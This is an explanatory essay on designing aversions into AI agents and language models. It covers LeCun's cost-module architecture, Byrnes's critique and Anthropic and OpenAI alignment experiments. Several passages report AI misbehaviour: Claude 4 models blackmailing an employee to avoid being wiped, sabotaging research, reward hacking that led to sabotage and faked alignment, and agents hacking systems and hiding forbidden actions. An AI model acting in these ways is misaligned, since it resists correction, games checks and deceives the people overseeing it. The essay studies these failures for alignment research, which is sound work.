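Turner doubts that genes can tie an aversion directly to a learned concept such as death, because they have to specify an animal's aversions before there is a brain to inspect. A designer of machines has more freedom. She can write a detector for some harm and wire it permanently into the agent's planning. She can also let the agent learn a concept, then find it inside the trained network and attach a strong negative value to it.

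### A fixed cost and a trainable critic

The most prominent plan for building aversions into a machine comes from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes an agent with several connected modules. One estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts what would follow from a sequence of actions. A cost module gives each current or predicted state a single number for the agent's discomfort. The agent looks for the sequence with the lowest total, carries out the first step and plans again. Higher numbers are worse, the reverse of reward.

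The score has two parts:

cost of a state = intrinsic cost + critic's estimate

The intrinsic cost measures how uncomfortable the agent's current state is, and experience doesn't change how the agent computes it. The critic is a trainable network that learns to predict later intrinsic costs. LeCun suggests that a robot's intrinsic cost could rise when something presses on it too hard, it gets close to a fire or its battery runs low. It could fall when the robot stands up, meets a new situation or sees that people nearby are happy. He compares pain to the intrinsic cost and fear to the critic's predictions.

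The two parts resemble a reward and a value estimate, but an ordinary reinforcement learner has to act before it receives a reward, whereas LeCun's agent has a built-in cost function that it can apply to situations it only imagines. Dawid and LeCun (2023) point out in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* that the agent can therefore predict a cost without acting.

Suppose the corridor robot has an intrinsic cost of 10 for being in a fire and 0 for everything else, and its world model predicts that the corridor leads to the fire. When the robot imagines going in, its memory stores the corridor together with the discomfort that followed, and the critic trains on that record. If each correction closes half the gap to 10, the critic's estimate for the corridor rises from 0 to 5 and then to 7.5. This robot reaches the same estimates that the earlier robot learned from being burned,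 but without leaving the hall.

The designer has set this robot's aversion to fire. The robot still has to learn where fires are and what leads to them, so it learns its aversions to corridors and frayed cables. Dawid and LeCun also place the influence of culture, norms and other people in the critic. But a critic that only predicts intrinsic costs can learn a norm only if breaking it tends to lead to something the fixed module registers, such as a person's pain. LeCun also allows the agent to learn instead by watching experts and inferring an objective that their behaviour seems to serve.

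LeCun wants the intrinsic cost protected from learning and outside modification, to prevent a collapse of behaviour or a drift toward bad behaviour. If a robot standing in a fire could retrain its own discomfort, it could easily reduce it by setting the cost of fire to 0 instead of walking out. The fixed module also gives some protection against forgetting. The critic may lose its estimate for the corridor, as a DQN can, but the planner will still reject the corridor whenever the world model predicts that it leads to a fire.

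This protection has gaps. The intrinsic cost is a weighted sum of terms such as heat, hunger and company, and a module called the configurator sets the weights to suit the task. If it sets the weight for heat to 0, the robot has no working aversion to fire, even though nobody has changed the heat detector. The agent can also train a fast policy to copy the results of its planning, which LeCun describes as a way to acquire skills. The agent uses neither its world model nor its costs when it acts from this policy, so an aversion stored in the policy could outlast the reason for it, as lever pressing can in heavily trained rats.

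### Maternal instincts and guardrails

LeCun's plan came up in August 2025 in a public exchange with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him. Hinton told the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas that any smart AI agent would soon try to stay alive and gain more control. To counter this, he proposed giving AI "maternal instincts", as Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*. A baby's control over its mother is the only case Hinton knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

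LeCun replied on LinkedIn that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of LeCun's own "objective-driven AI". TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"* quotes him as wanting to "hardwire the architecture" so that AI systems can pursue only the objectives people give them, subject to guardrails. The two essential guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy, and LeCun would add many simpler ones. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* gives two of his examples: not running people over, and not swinging an arm near people, especially when holding a kitchen knife.

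Hinton and LeCun agree less than LeCun's reply suggests. Hinton argued that trying to keep machines subservient won't work, whereas submission is one of LeCun's main guardrails. Caring for someone can require not submitting to them, as when a mother refuses to let her baby have the kitchen knife it is reaching for.

LeCun also leaves it unclear whether a guardrail is a constraint or an aversion. On LinkedIn he described limits on what a system can do, which would be constraints. In the 2022 design, however, safety terms are costs, and Meta AI lists violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints among the causes of discomfort. Other costs can outweigh a safety cost. If hitting a pedestrian has a cost of 1,000, a car that minimises its expected cost will accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of hitting one to avoid any discomfort with a cost greater than 1.

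As a precedent, LeCun pointed to the drives that evolution has hard-wired into parents. These drives also lead humans and many other species to protect helpless or cute animals that are not their own young. This gives some hope that a similar drive could lead machines to protect people, but it also suggests that the drive responds to rather crude cues. A machine that relied on equally crude cues might care for dolls as readily as for people.

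In 2025 Hinton argued that most caring AI systems wouldn't want to remove their maternal instinct, because they wouldn't want people to die. But in October 2026, at the Starmus festival in Tenerife, he questioned whether a protective drive would last in systems that can rewrite their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026). Both remarks can be true, because a system with a reason not to delete its care on purpose could still change it unknowingly while rewriting something else. Hinton doesn't think today's systems have such a drive. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes him as saying that their main concern is to achieve whatever goal people give them.

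*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun blames the recent cases of AI agents hacking other systems on badly designed test environments, since the agents did exactly what people had asked. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he said in Seoul on 12 October that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. Fine-tuning is further training, so an aversion it produces is learned, unlike the guardrails he wants to hard-wire.

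### What the fixed module would have to contain

A designer who adopts LeCun's plan has to write the intrinsic cost. Byrnes (2023) argues in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that nobody knows how to do this for a powerful agent, and that LeCun's examples would probably produce an agent that tries to escape human control.

Byrnes starts with hunger, pain and curiosity. A robot whose discomfort rises as its battery runs down has a reason to make sure it can always recharge. If it works out that people might refuse to recharge it, it can reduce the risk by charming them or getting its own access to electricity. People might also hurt the robot or give it nothing interesting to do, and control over its situation would protect it against both. So the robot has reasons to seek control even though the designer never gave it a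 drive to do so.

Byrnes thinks removing these three terms would not help much. The agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and useful aims such as designing a better solar cell also give it reasons to seek control. Treating the agent well would not be enough either. People who feel hunger and pain can still be lovely colleagues, but they also have drives toward kindness and friendship. Sociopaths feel hunger, pain and curiosity too, and being kind to them doesn't make them kind in return.

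The argument shows that the robot has a reason to seek control, but how strong that reason is depends on the circumstances. Suppose that the robot receives a penalty of 10 when its battery runs out, and that its owners forget to recharge it on one day in a thousand. Having its own power supply would reduce its average daily penalty by only 0.01. Over ten years, though, the reduction adds up to about 37, so a robot that plans far ahead might still put considerable effort into getting one.

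LeCun's design also includes kinder terms, such as discomfort at people's pain. He doesn't explain how to compute them, so Byrnes suggests a plausible method. Workers would watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether a nearby person is happy, is praising the robot or is in pain. The designers would combine the ratings into one score, with pain counting against it, then train a network to predict the score and freeze that network inside the intrinsic cost module.

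This classifier could give high scores to situations nobody wants. Byrnes imagines an AI that straps people to beds and keeps them on heroin, so that they are close by, free of pain and full of praise for it. The AI might also fool the classifier without involving anyone. If it enjoys watching films of happy people, it might start editing the films and discover that some odd textures raise the score further. It would then have a reason to stop people switching the film off.

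Generalization can fail at two points in this design. The classifier may misclassify scenes unlike those the workers rated, and the critic, which learned from past discomfort, may make wrong predictions about plans unlike any in its experience. Even a perfect classifier would not correct the critic's mistakes, and a critic that predicted the classifier's output perfectly would reproduce the classifier's errors.

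The agent's search for good plans makes these errors more dangerous, because an agent that looks for the lowest estimated cost also tends to find the largest underestimates. Suppose that every familiar plan has a true cost of 10 and that the critic's estimates for such plans have a standard deviation of 1. Strange plans have a true cost of 20, but the critic has no experience with them, so its estimates have a standard deviation of 5. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the best-looking plan of each kind has these estimated costs on average:

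| Plans considered of each kind | Best-looking familiar plan | Best-looking strange plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5 | 12.3 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.8 | 3.8 |

An agent that considers ten familiar plans and ten strange ones will usually choose a familiar one. If it considers a thousand of each, it will almost always choose a strange one that is actually twice as bad. Byrnes sees some promise in making the agent dislike unusual ideas, but he expects the obvious ways of doing so to cripple its ability to learn and invent.

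### Replies to Byrnes

One reader objected that the intrinsic cost module would read the world model's internal description of the situation rather than raw video, which might make the module harder to fool. Byrnes granted that this could make the classifier's errors less bad, but thought it would make labelling much harder. If the agent notices somebody who is physically comfortable but emotionally distressed, the right label depends on whether the agent is attending to the comfort or the distress.

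Byrnes also asked how a fixed module could read a description that keeps changing as the agent learns. Suppose the module responds to a pattern of activity that stands for a person in pain. After another year of learning, the same pattern might stand for a person exercising. The agent would then be averse to people exercising, even though its intrinsic cost had not changed. LeCun's immutable module therefore preserves an aversion only if the meaning of its inputs stays the same. A commenter suggested slowing the world model's learning so much that its higher levels would hardly change in five years. That could help, but it would also slow the learning of an agent that LeCun wants to learn as efficiently as people do.

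*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) replies to Byrnes point by point and adds an "Altruism Controller" to LeCun's design, meant to make the agent produce kinder plans after a failure. The essay concedes that this controller could fail too, or the robot could tamper with it. A robot that can tamper with itself could also change the "immutable" intrinsic cost. *Aligning an H-JEPA agent* instead suggests having a language model supply examples of ethical plans. It expects that the model would sometimes find no ethical way to succeed and would then recommend doing nothing.

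LeCun's own public statements are more general. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he predicts that people will remain the "boss" of AI systems that surpass them at research, because people will decide what the systems work on. He doesn't explain there what design would keep the systems obedient.

LeCun's 2022 paper is a statement of a vision and leaves many other parts of the design just as vague, but Byrnes does not accept this as a defence. He says that if someone proposed to engineer a new intelligent species and gave only a few sentences to whether it would care about people, that question would have to come before all the others. He does not claim that the problem is insoluble. The existence of kind people is decent evidence that some set of drives can produce kindness, although it may also require growing up with a human body in a human community. Hinton's maternal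 instinct would need the same missing piece, a part of the machine that detects people and judges how they are doing.

### Attaching a value to a learned concept

A designer could use the detector for human suffering that the agent has already learned instead of writing one. Byrnes and John Wentworth have each proposed a version of this idea, and Byrnes (2025) compares them in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. In Byrnes's "Plan for mediocre alignment", researchers first let the agent learn about the world. They then use interpretability methods, which are tools for working out what a network's internal activity represents, to find a concept such as human flourishing. Finally, they edit the critic so that the agent wants human flourishing very strongly. To create an aversion, they could give the concept of a person in pain a strongly negative value.

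Wentworth's *Just Retarget the Search* (2022) is similar to Byrnes's proposal, but Byrnes expects an advanced agent to keep its beliefs and desires in separate places, whereas Wentworth expects one large learned structure that contains both. Byrnes's version would be easier to carry out because researchers would know where to make the edit. Either implant would be more direct than the one in Vetere's mice, which had to learn their aversion from false signals.

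Experiments on much simpler networks show that edits of this kind can change what an agent seeks. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that guides a simulated mouse to cheese. The researchers found 11 channels that track the cheese's location. They could partly control where the mouse went by changing the activity in these channels, without retraining the network.

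In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues did something similar with language models. They compared a model's internal activity when it showed a trait, such as flattering users, with its activity when it did not. The difference gave them a direction that they could add to or subtract from the network's activity while the model was writing. Subtracting it reduced the trait but could also make the model worse at other tasks. Neither experiment amounts to Byrnes's plan, because the mouse's network has no separate critic to edit and a model that flatters less has not necessarily become averse to flattery.

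### When the agent keeps learning

Later experience can erase an edited aversion, just as it erased the number that the designer wrote into the corridor robot's table. Byrnes distinguishes learning that changes beliefs from learning that changes desires. Someone who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda gains a belief but wants the same things as before, while someone who tries a new activity and enjoys it gains a desire. An agent has to keep learning facts to be useful, but its designers could pause or limit the learning that changes its desires.

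If that learning continues, the edit may fade even if the agent never hurts anyone. Suppose designers edit the critic of a LeCun-style agent to assign a cost of 50 to someone being in pain, but the fixed module has no term for other people's pain. Whenever the agent imagines somebody in pain, the fixed module returns 0, and the critic moves its estimate toward 0. If each correction reduces the estimate by a tenth, it falls to about 6 after 20 such thoughts. Byrnes therefore suggests changing the learning rule so that the inserted desire can't fade and no other desire can become comparably strong.

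Continued learning also brings an agent's desires closer to the reward function as written, including its mistakes. Byrnes calls this "over-sculpting", and it leads to specification gaming. For example, an agent rewarded for positive human feedback might learn to force people to give it.

The main danger of stopping too early is that the edited concept may not fit new situations. A concept is a set of associations that usually occur together, but in unusual cases only some of them may apply. A patient under anaesthetic feels no pain while a surgeon cuts, so an agent averse to people in pain might not object to unnecessary surgery. Byrnes's example is whether it would be helpful to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. A person can think about such a case and consult their feelings, but an edited agent has no comparable instincts. It might form a preference almost at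 random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace the old concept with a new one with no value attached, and become indifferent.

Byrnes thinks people underestimate this problem because words such as "flourishing" partly mean "good". When people ask whether some strange future would count as flourishing, they draw on all their moral judgement, so the concept seems to apply everywhere. But the agent would only be matching the future against a pattern. More precise concepts could avoid the difficulty, but Byrnes knows of none that are also both safe for a powerful agent to pursue single-mindedly and useful against other, dangerous AI systems.

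A commenter replied that language models such as Claude Opus already reason in detail about unfamiliar cases, using moral intuitions from their training. The commenter also argued that culture supplies much of human morality, since for most of history people lived beside slaves and saw little wrong with it, whatever their instincts. The example of slavery is a good reason to think that instinct accounts for less of human judgement than Byrnes suggests. But it doesn't show that intuitions from training would hold up in a world unlike anything in the training data. Byrnes notes that the internet contains so much science fiction that even strange scenarios are familiar to a language model.

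Since both extremes have problems, Byrnes looks for ways to let desires change in some situations and not in others. He thinks human compassion works like this. In his account, a circuit in the brain learns to recognise other people, but only while the senses detect a real person. It stops learning at other times, though it still responds to the thought of someone suffering. The spider circuit described earlier needed a similar rule so that the fear would persist when the person's eyes were shut. The rule would explain why most people don't gradually learn to mistreat friends who are out of sight.

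The same rule can preserve a mistake. The idea of a spider may frighten someone so much that even thousands of encounters with harmless spiders never correct the fear, and undoing it may take carefully designed exposure therapy. A fixed aversion to harming people would be just as hard to correct if it were attached to the wrong concept.

An advanced agent might also control its own learning. It could avoid experiences that would change what it wants, just as some people avoid addictive drugs. It could also change its own learning rate, which people can't do. Designers would welcome this control if the agent had the aversions they intended, but otherwise it would keep them from correcting the agent.

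*Persona Vectors* offers some evidence on keeping a trait stable during further training. Fine-tuning on flawed examples pushed models toward unwanted traits, but the push was smaller when the researchers added the direction for the trait during training. Their explanation is that the model then had to change less to fit the examples. The method requires someone to know in advance which trait to protect against.

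### Between hard-coded and learned

Many designs combine a written aversion with a learned one. In *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (first posted in 2023), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi survey attempts to give machines morality and place them on a continuum, from explicit rules written by a designer to systems that learn entirely from examples or human feedback, without any stated moral principle. They find that popular methods cluster at the two ends, and they recommend mixtures, which could be adaptable while remaining easier to understand and control.

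One mixed approach gives an ordinary learner an extra reward based on a moral principle. Suppose that two agents repeatedly choose whether to share or cheat. Each earns 3 if both share, and an agent that cheats a sharing partner earns 4. The designer adds a penalty of 3 for cheating a partner who shared in the previous round. If that partner shares again, cheating now earns 1 instead of 4, so sharing is better in that round. The designer has set a principle against betrayal, but the agent still has to learn how its partners behave and what its own choices lead to.

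LeCun's design belongs in the middle of the continuum because the designer writes the intrinsic cost and the agent trains the critic. An edited concept belongs there too, but the roles differ, since the agent learns what a person in pain is and the designer decides that the agent should be averse to that.

The continuum measures how explicitly designers state the values they want an agent to have, not how much control they have over those values. Training on human feedback is at the learned end because nobody has to write down a principle for the agent. But the developer may still have chosen the people who give the feedback and told them which answers to rate poorly.

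## How language models acquire aversions

Language models are trained on human feedback fairly late, after they have already learned a great deal about what people, and machines in stories, try to avoid. If a chatbot declines to help someone forge a signature, its reluctance may come from the text it first learned to predict, from raters who preferred a refusal, or from a written principle about honesty. Later training on tasks with rewards can strengthen or weaken that reluctance.

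### Predicting what people wrote

Developers begin by giving a neural network a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. The network predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it, and training adjusts the network to reduce its loss:

loss = −ln(probability the network gave to the token that actually came next)

Suppose a story reads "She touched the hotplate and screamed". If the network gives "screamed" a probability of 0.05, the loss on that word is 3.0. After training on many similar stories, it may give the word a probability of 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.7. The loss measures only how well the network predicts the word. If people usually laughed when they touched hotplates, the same training would push the network toward "laughed".

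During pretraining, a network learns about burns from text by people who burned themselves or heard about someone who had. Nobody attaches a penalty to burns, and the network is never burned. It learns like the girl whose father told her about his burn. But the girl then kept her hand off the stove, whereas a pretrained network will continue a story about a reckless cook as readily as one about a careful cook. So although it has learned about many aversions, it is hard to say that any of them is its own.

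A language model has also learned how artificial intelligence behaves in science fiction. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think this is largely why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests. In one test, the model handled a company's email, which showed that an employee called Kyle was about to wipe the model and was having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle called off the wipe. The researchers suggest that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go.

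A similar test, about sabotaging cancer research, supports this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scene had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. It still misbehaved fairly often as Claude, but some of its reluctance was evidently specific to the character its developers had trained it to play. Early training text strongly influences models, which is one reason for "model raising", a proposal to put values into that text from the start.

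### Learning from preferred answers

To turn the network into an assistant, developers first train it on examples of good answers. They then ask people to compare pairs of answers, and train a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the ones people prefer. The usual formula is

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the reward model gives 3 to a refusal to forge a signature and 1 to a helpful forgery, it predicts that people will prefer the refusal 88% of the time. The developers then train the assistant to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for straying too far from its previous behaviour. If this training works perfectly, the assistant ends up with

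new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty for straying. Suppose the assistant used to refuse 10% of the time and otherwise forged the signature. With β = 0.5, the two-point difference in score multiplies the odds of refusing by e⁴, or about 55, so it now refuses 86% of the time. In a situation where the reward model gives both answers the same score, it still refuses only 10% of the time. The final reluctance therefore depends on the old text as well as on the raters.

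The developer sets the raters' instructions, but the assistant learns from scores on its own answers. This is a form of trial and error, although no real harm, such as a forged signature, has to occur. The raters rely on what they already know about the harm, as the contractors did in the apple-collecting experiment.

Kutasov and colleagues found a gap in Claude 4's training that resembles the case of equal scores. Most of the data meant to teach it good behaviour consisted of ordinary chats without tool use, which had been enough for a chatbot but not for an agent that reads email and acts on it. The researchers had also considered whether Anthropic's training had accidentally rewarded blackmail, or whether training for other skills had caused it. They rejected both explanations because further reinforcement learning improved the models' behaviour even without any new remedy.

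### Principles and tasks

Developers can write down what they want instead of relying entirely on raters. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its main models, and is addressed primarily to Claude. It uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because Anthropic expects a model trained on human text to reason with human concepts. In a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model revises its own answers to fit written principles, and a model also judges which of two answers fits them better. Developers can also have the model learn the principles as text. Anthropic's alignment blog lists Model Spec Midtraining, which teaches a model its specification before the training meant to align it.

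A written principle comes closer to setting an aversion directly than a rating does, because someone chose its wording. But the model still has to learn to act on the principle, and it could learn to recite a rule against deception while continuing to deceive.

Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. The model may learn to avoid careless errors because they lower its score. If it can pass by tampering with the tests, it may learn to do that instead. Any reluctance to cheat that it acquired earlier would then lower its score.

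### Training on actions and training on reasons

To reduce blackmail and similar behaviour, Kutasov and colleagues first tried training on situations similar to those in the tests. They had Claude write tens of thousands of dilemmas in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing system. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts, selected to include only those in which the AI resisted the temptation. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

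They next changed the answers by giving the model an extra instruction while it generated them, then removing that instruction before training. The most effective instruction was to oppose deception, think carefully about the role of AI agents and leave final decisions to people. The model again resisted every temptation, but it more often discussed its ethical reasons instead of simply ignoring the unethical option. Training on these answers reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

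The most efficient data put the user in the dilemma instead of the AI. In these chats, the user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asks Claude for advice. Claude wrote and revised the questions, drafted an answer, and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. The model took no action in these chats, but the tests required it to use tools and act by itself.

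| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% or less |

Training on the advice data matched the result of training on the largest set of dilemmas, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score of the models compared in a separate automated audit, which looks for misaligned behaviour in a wider range of situations. Training the model to resist temptations similar to those in the tests improved its test results without a matching improvement in the audit. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it can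 hide a problem from the test meant to detect it.

A released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed a similar pattern. After Anthropic trained it on dilemmas resembling the tests, its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations very different from those dilemmas, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which did not receive this training.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why some actions are better can work better than only showing it the actions. Parents who explain their rules hope the same is true of children. The best evidence is the comparison between 15% and 3%, because the AI did the right thing in both sets of transcripts. But the instruction that produced the better answers also encouraged openness and deference to people, so the answers may have differed in more than their explanations. Leaving out the final rewriting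 of the advice data raised misbehaviour from about 1% to 19%, so asking for advice was evidently not enough, and the quality of the answers mattered a great deal. The rewriting may have improved the advice as well as the reasons given for it.

The researchers also tried to change what the model had learned from pretraining. They trained the pretrained network further on fictional stories about AI behaving well and synthetic documents about Claude's constitution. Many of the stories were about everyday situations such as a difficult conversation, and some showed the AI setting boundaries or dealing with self-criticism. None targeted blackmail. After some ordinary chat training, a model trained on a large collection of this material blackmailed people in 19% of runs, compared with 65% for a model that had not been trained on it.

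The documents taught the constitution better than chats with the same content. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model learns during pretraining to take in facts from documents, whereas a chat full of unfamiliar claims might teach it that the assistant makes things up. To test whether the benefit would last, they trained several versions of a smaller model, in the class of Claude Haiku, with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The versions already trained on documents about the constitution kept their advantage.

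Small changes to the reinforcement learning helped too. The researchers took chats that contained harmful requests, varied the developer's instructions more, and added tool descriptions, although the model never needed the tools. The model then improved faster on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests. Kutasov and colleagues caution that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating, and they say they don't fully understand why the documents work.

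### How far the training carries over

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), a colleague at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This agrees with what happened when Kutasov and colleagues trained on dilemmas close to the test. It fits less well with the results from the advice data, though a method can generalize further than earlier ones and still not change behaviour in many situations. Lindsey is also giving a general judgement from inside the company, not reporting a single experiment. As background, he mentions recent cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

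Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents design training to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The agents trained models against public benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark they had not trained against, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents did better than 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, Anthropic notes that the audits are only proxies for real misbehaviour and that nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

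OpenAI has reported that rewarding traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction in realistic scenarios improves a model's behaviour on several other tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model. They got much weaker results with other models, perhaps because their training data was not good enough or because newer models had less room to improve. On this evidence, whether training one behaviour improves others depends heavily on the data and the model, so a developer can't assume wider improvement from a good score on the behaviour she trained.

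### When a narrow lesson changes much else

Bad behavior learned in training can also generalize, sometimes much further than anyone intended. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave almost no such answers.

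In a control experiment, the assistant wrote the same flawed code, but the user had asked for insecure examples for a computer security class. The model trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned, so the code alone can't explain the effect.

One plausible explanation is that training shifts the model toward the kind of character who would write the examples. Suppose the model starts out assigning a 1% probability to a malicious assistant and 99% to a well-meaning one. A malicious assistant inserts a flaw unasked 90% of the time, and a well-meaning one does so by mistake 1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the malicious assistant rises to 48% after one flawed program and 99% after two. If the user asked for the flaw, both assistants would supply it equally often, so the probability stays at 1%. Fine-tuning doesn't literally do this calculation, but researchers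 at OpenAI have found some support for the explanation. They identified a pattern of activity inside a model that was associated with morally questionable characters and contributed to the broad misalignment.

The researchers in these experiments deliberately trained models on bad examples. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that the problem can also arise from rewards. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks that they knew it could cheat on. One trick was to end a program early so that the tests counted it as a success. The rewards reinforced only the cheating, but as the model learned to cheat, it also became more willing to cooperate with malicious people and to pretend to be aligned. When the researchers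 asked it to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

Standard training on human feedback, using ordinary chats, made this model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Like Claude 4, it was less reluctant to do harm as an agent than in chats.

The researchers then added a line to the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. The rewards and the rewarded actions were essentially the same, so the added line made the difference. Cheating went against the developer's wishes unless the instructions permitted it, and without that permission the model apparently learned something general about acting against people's wishes.

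Kutasov and colleagues report what looks like the reverse effect. Training on examples of very good behaviour reduced misbehaviour more when an instruction to be ruthless came before the examples. In terms of the two characters, an assistant that stays honest when told to be ruthless gives stronger evidence of being honest than one given no such instruction.

These findings complicate the idea that a designer sets an aversion by choosing a penalty. A penalty of −10 has the same effect on a robot that learns from a table of values, whatever anyone has told it. But the words around a language model's reward can affect whether it learns only to cheat on certain tasks or also loses its reluctance to deceive and sabotage.

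### Aversions or trained outputs

A model that refuses whenever it reads certain words has only a trained response to those words. If a model is averse to the outcome itself, it should still avoid that outcome when the wording changes.

By this standard, a model that resists blackmail in familiar scenes but behaves badly elsewhere has at most a narrow aversion. The model trained to give advice more plausibly has a broader one. It learned to object when a user considered deceiving or coercing somebody, and then avoided such actions itself in a very different setting. The transfer suggests that it represents something common to both situations. It may instead have learned a more general way of playing a principled character, and some evidence supports this. Even Claude Opus 4.5 answers differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe, so it has not completely adopted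 the character's views.

A model's written reasoning is becoming less reliable evidence of why it avoided something. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers therefore increasingly have to examine the model's internal activity.

Another approach tests whether a model weighs a harm against something else, as an animal may put up with cold to get better food. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) told nine models to get as many points as possible by choosing 1, 2 or 3, with each number worth that many points. Choosing 3 would also bring "a momentary feeling of pain", rated either on a scale up to 10 or in words from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". They asked each question 50 times. When the prompt didn't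 mention pain, every model chose 3 every time.

On the numerical scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly chose 3 when the pain was slight and mostly gave up the extra point when it was severe. Each additional level of pain multiplied Claude 3.5 Sonnet's odds of choosing 3 by 0.06, so a 50% chance at one level would fall to about 6% at the next. For GPT-4o the factor was 0.2, which would lower a 50% chance to 17%. For LLaMA 3.1-8b, the smallest of Meta's models in the study, it was 0.90, which would lower it only to 47%.

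Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the painful option no matter how slight the pain was, which looked more like following a rule than making a trade-off. Keeling and colleagues suspect that safety training hid any sensitivity to the degree of pain. Claude 3 Opus refused to play more than three-quarters of the time when the pain was "extremely intense", and sometimes explained that it would not encourage self-harm even hypothetically. But it refused less than a tenth of the time when the pain was "excruciating", so it apparently did not treat that as worse. It also often refused when another option offered intense pleasure, which it associated with addiction.

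In a second game, choosing 2 brought pleasure instead. Command R+ was the only model to switch in both games with both kinds of scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave up points to avoid pain but almost never to gain pleasure. The researchers suggest that training it to be helpful made it stick to the user's goal of maximising points.

No model felt pain after choosing 3, as far as anyone knows, and the researchers had no way of inflicting any. The game therefore tests how a model responds to a description of pain, and a model could succeed by predicting what a person would choose. Keeling and colleagues take seriously what they call a moderately deflationary view, on which the models represent how strongly pain motivates people without being motivated by it themselves. They also say that trade-offs are weaker evidence of feeling in a language model than in an animal with a nervous system like ours.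 The results show that several models from 2024 had a graded representation of how bad pain is, which is necessary for an aversion to pain but not sufficient.

Later experiments used choices that were less like quiz questions. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) let Claude models move around a virtual environment where different places offered different topics, and added costs and rewards. The models' behaviour often matched their stated preferences, though more closely for some models and conditions than for others. Their answers to a questionnaire about well-being also changed when the researchers reworded the prompts in ways that shouldn't matter.

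Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave it pairs of tasks and let it choose one or neither. It generally preferred harmless tasks to doing nothing, and doing nothing to harmful tasks. When it could end simulated conversations with abusive users, it tended to do so. These results are better evidence of a standing disposition than a single refusal is, because the model was choosing between outcomes instead of answering a harmful request. But Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful requests, and that training could have produced both results.

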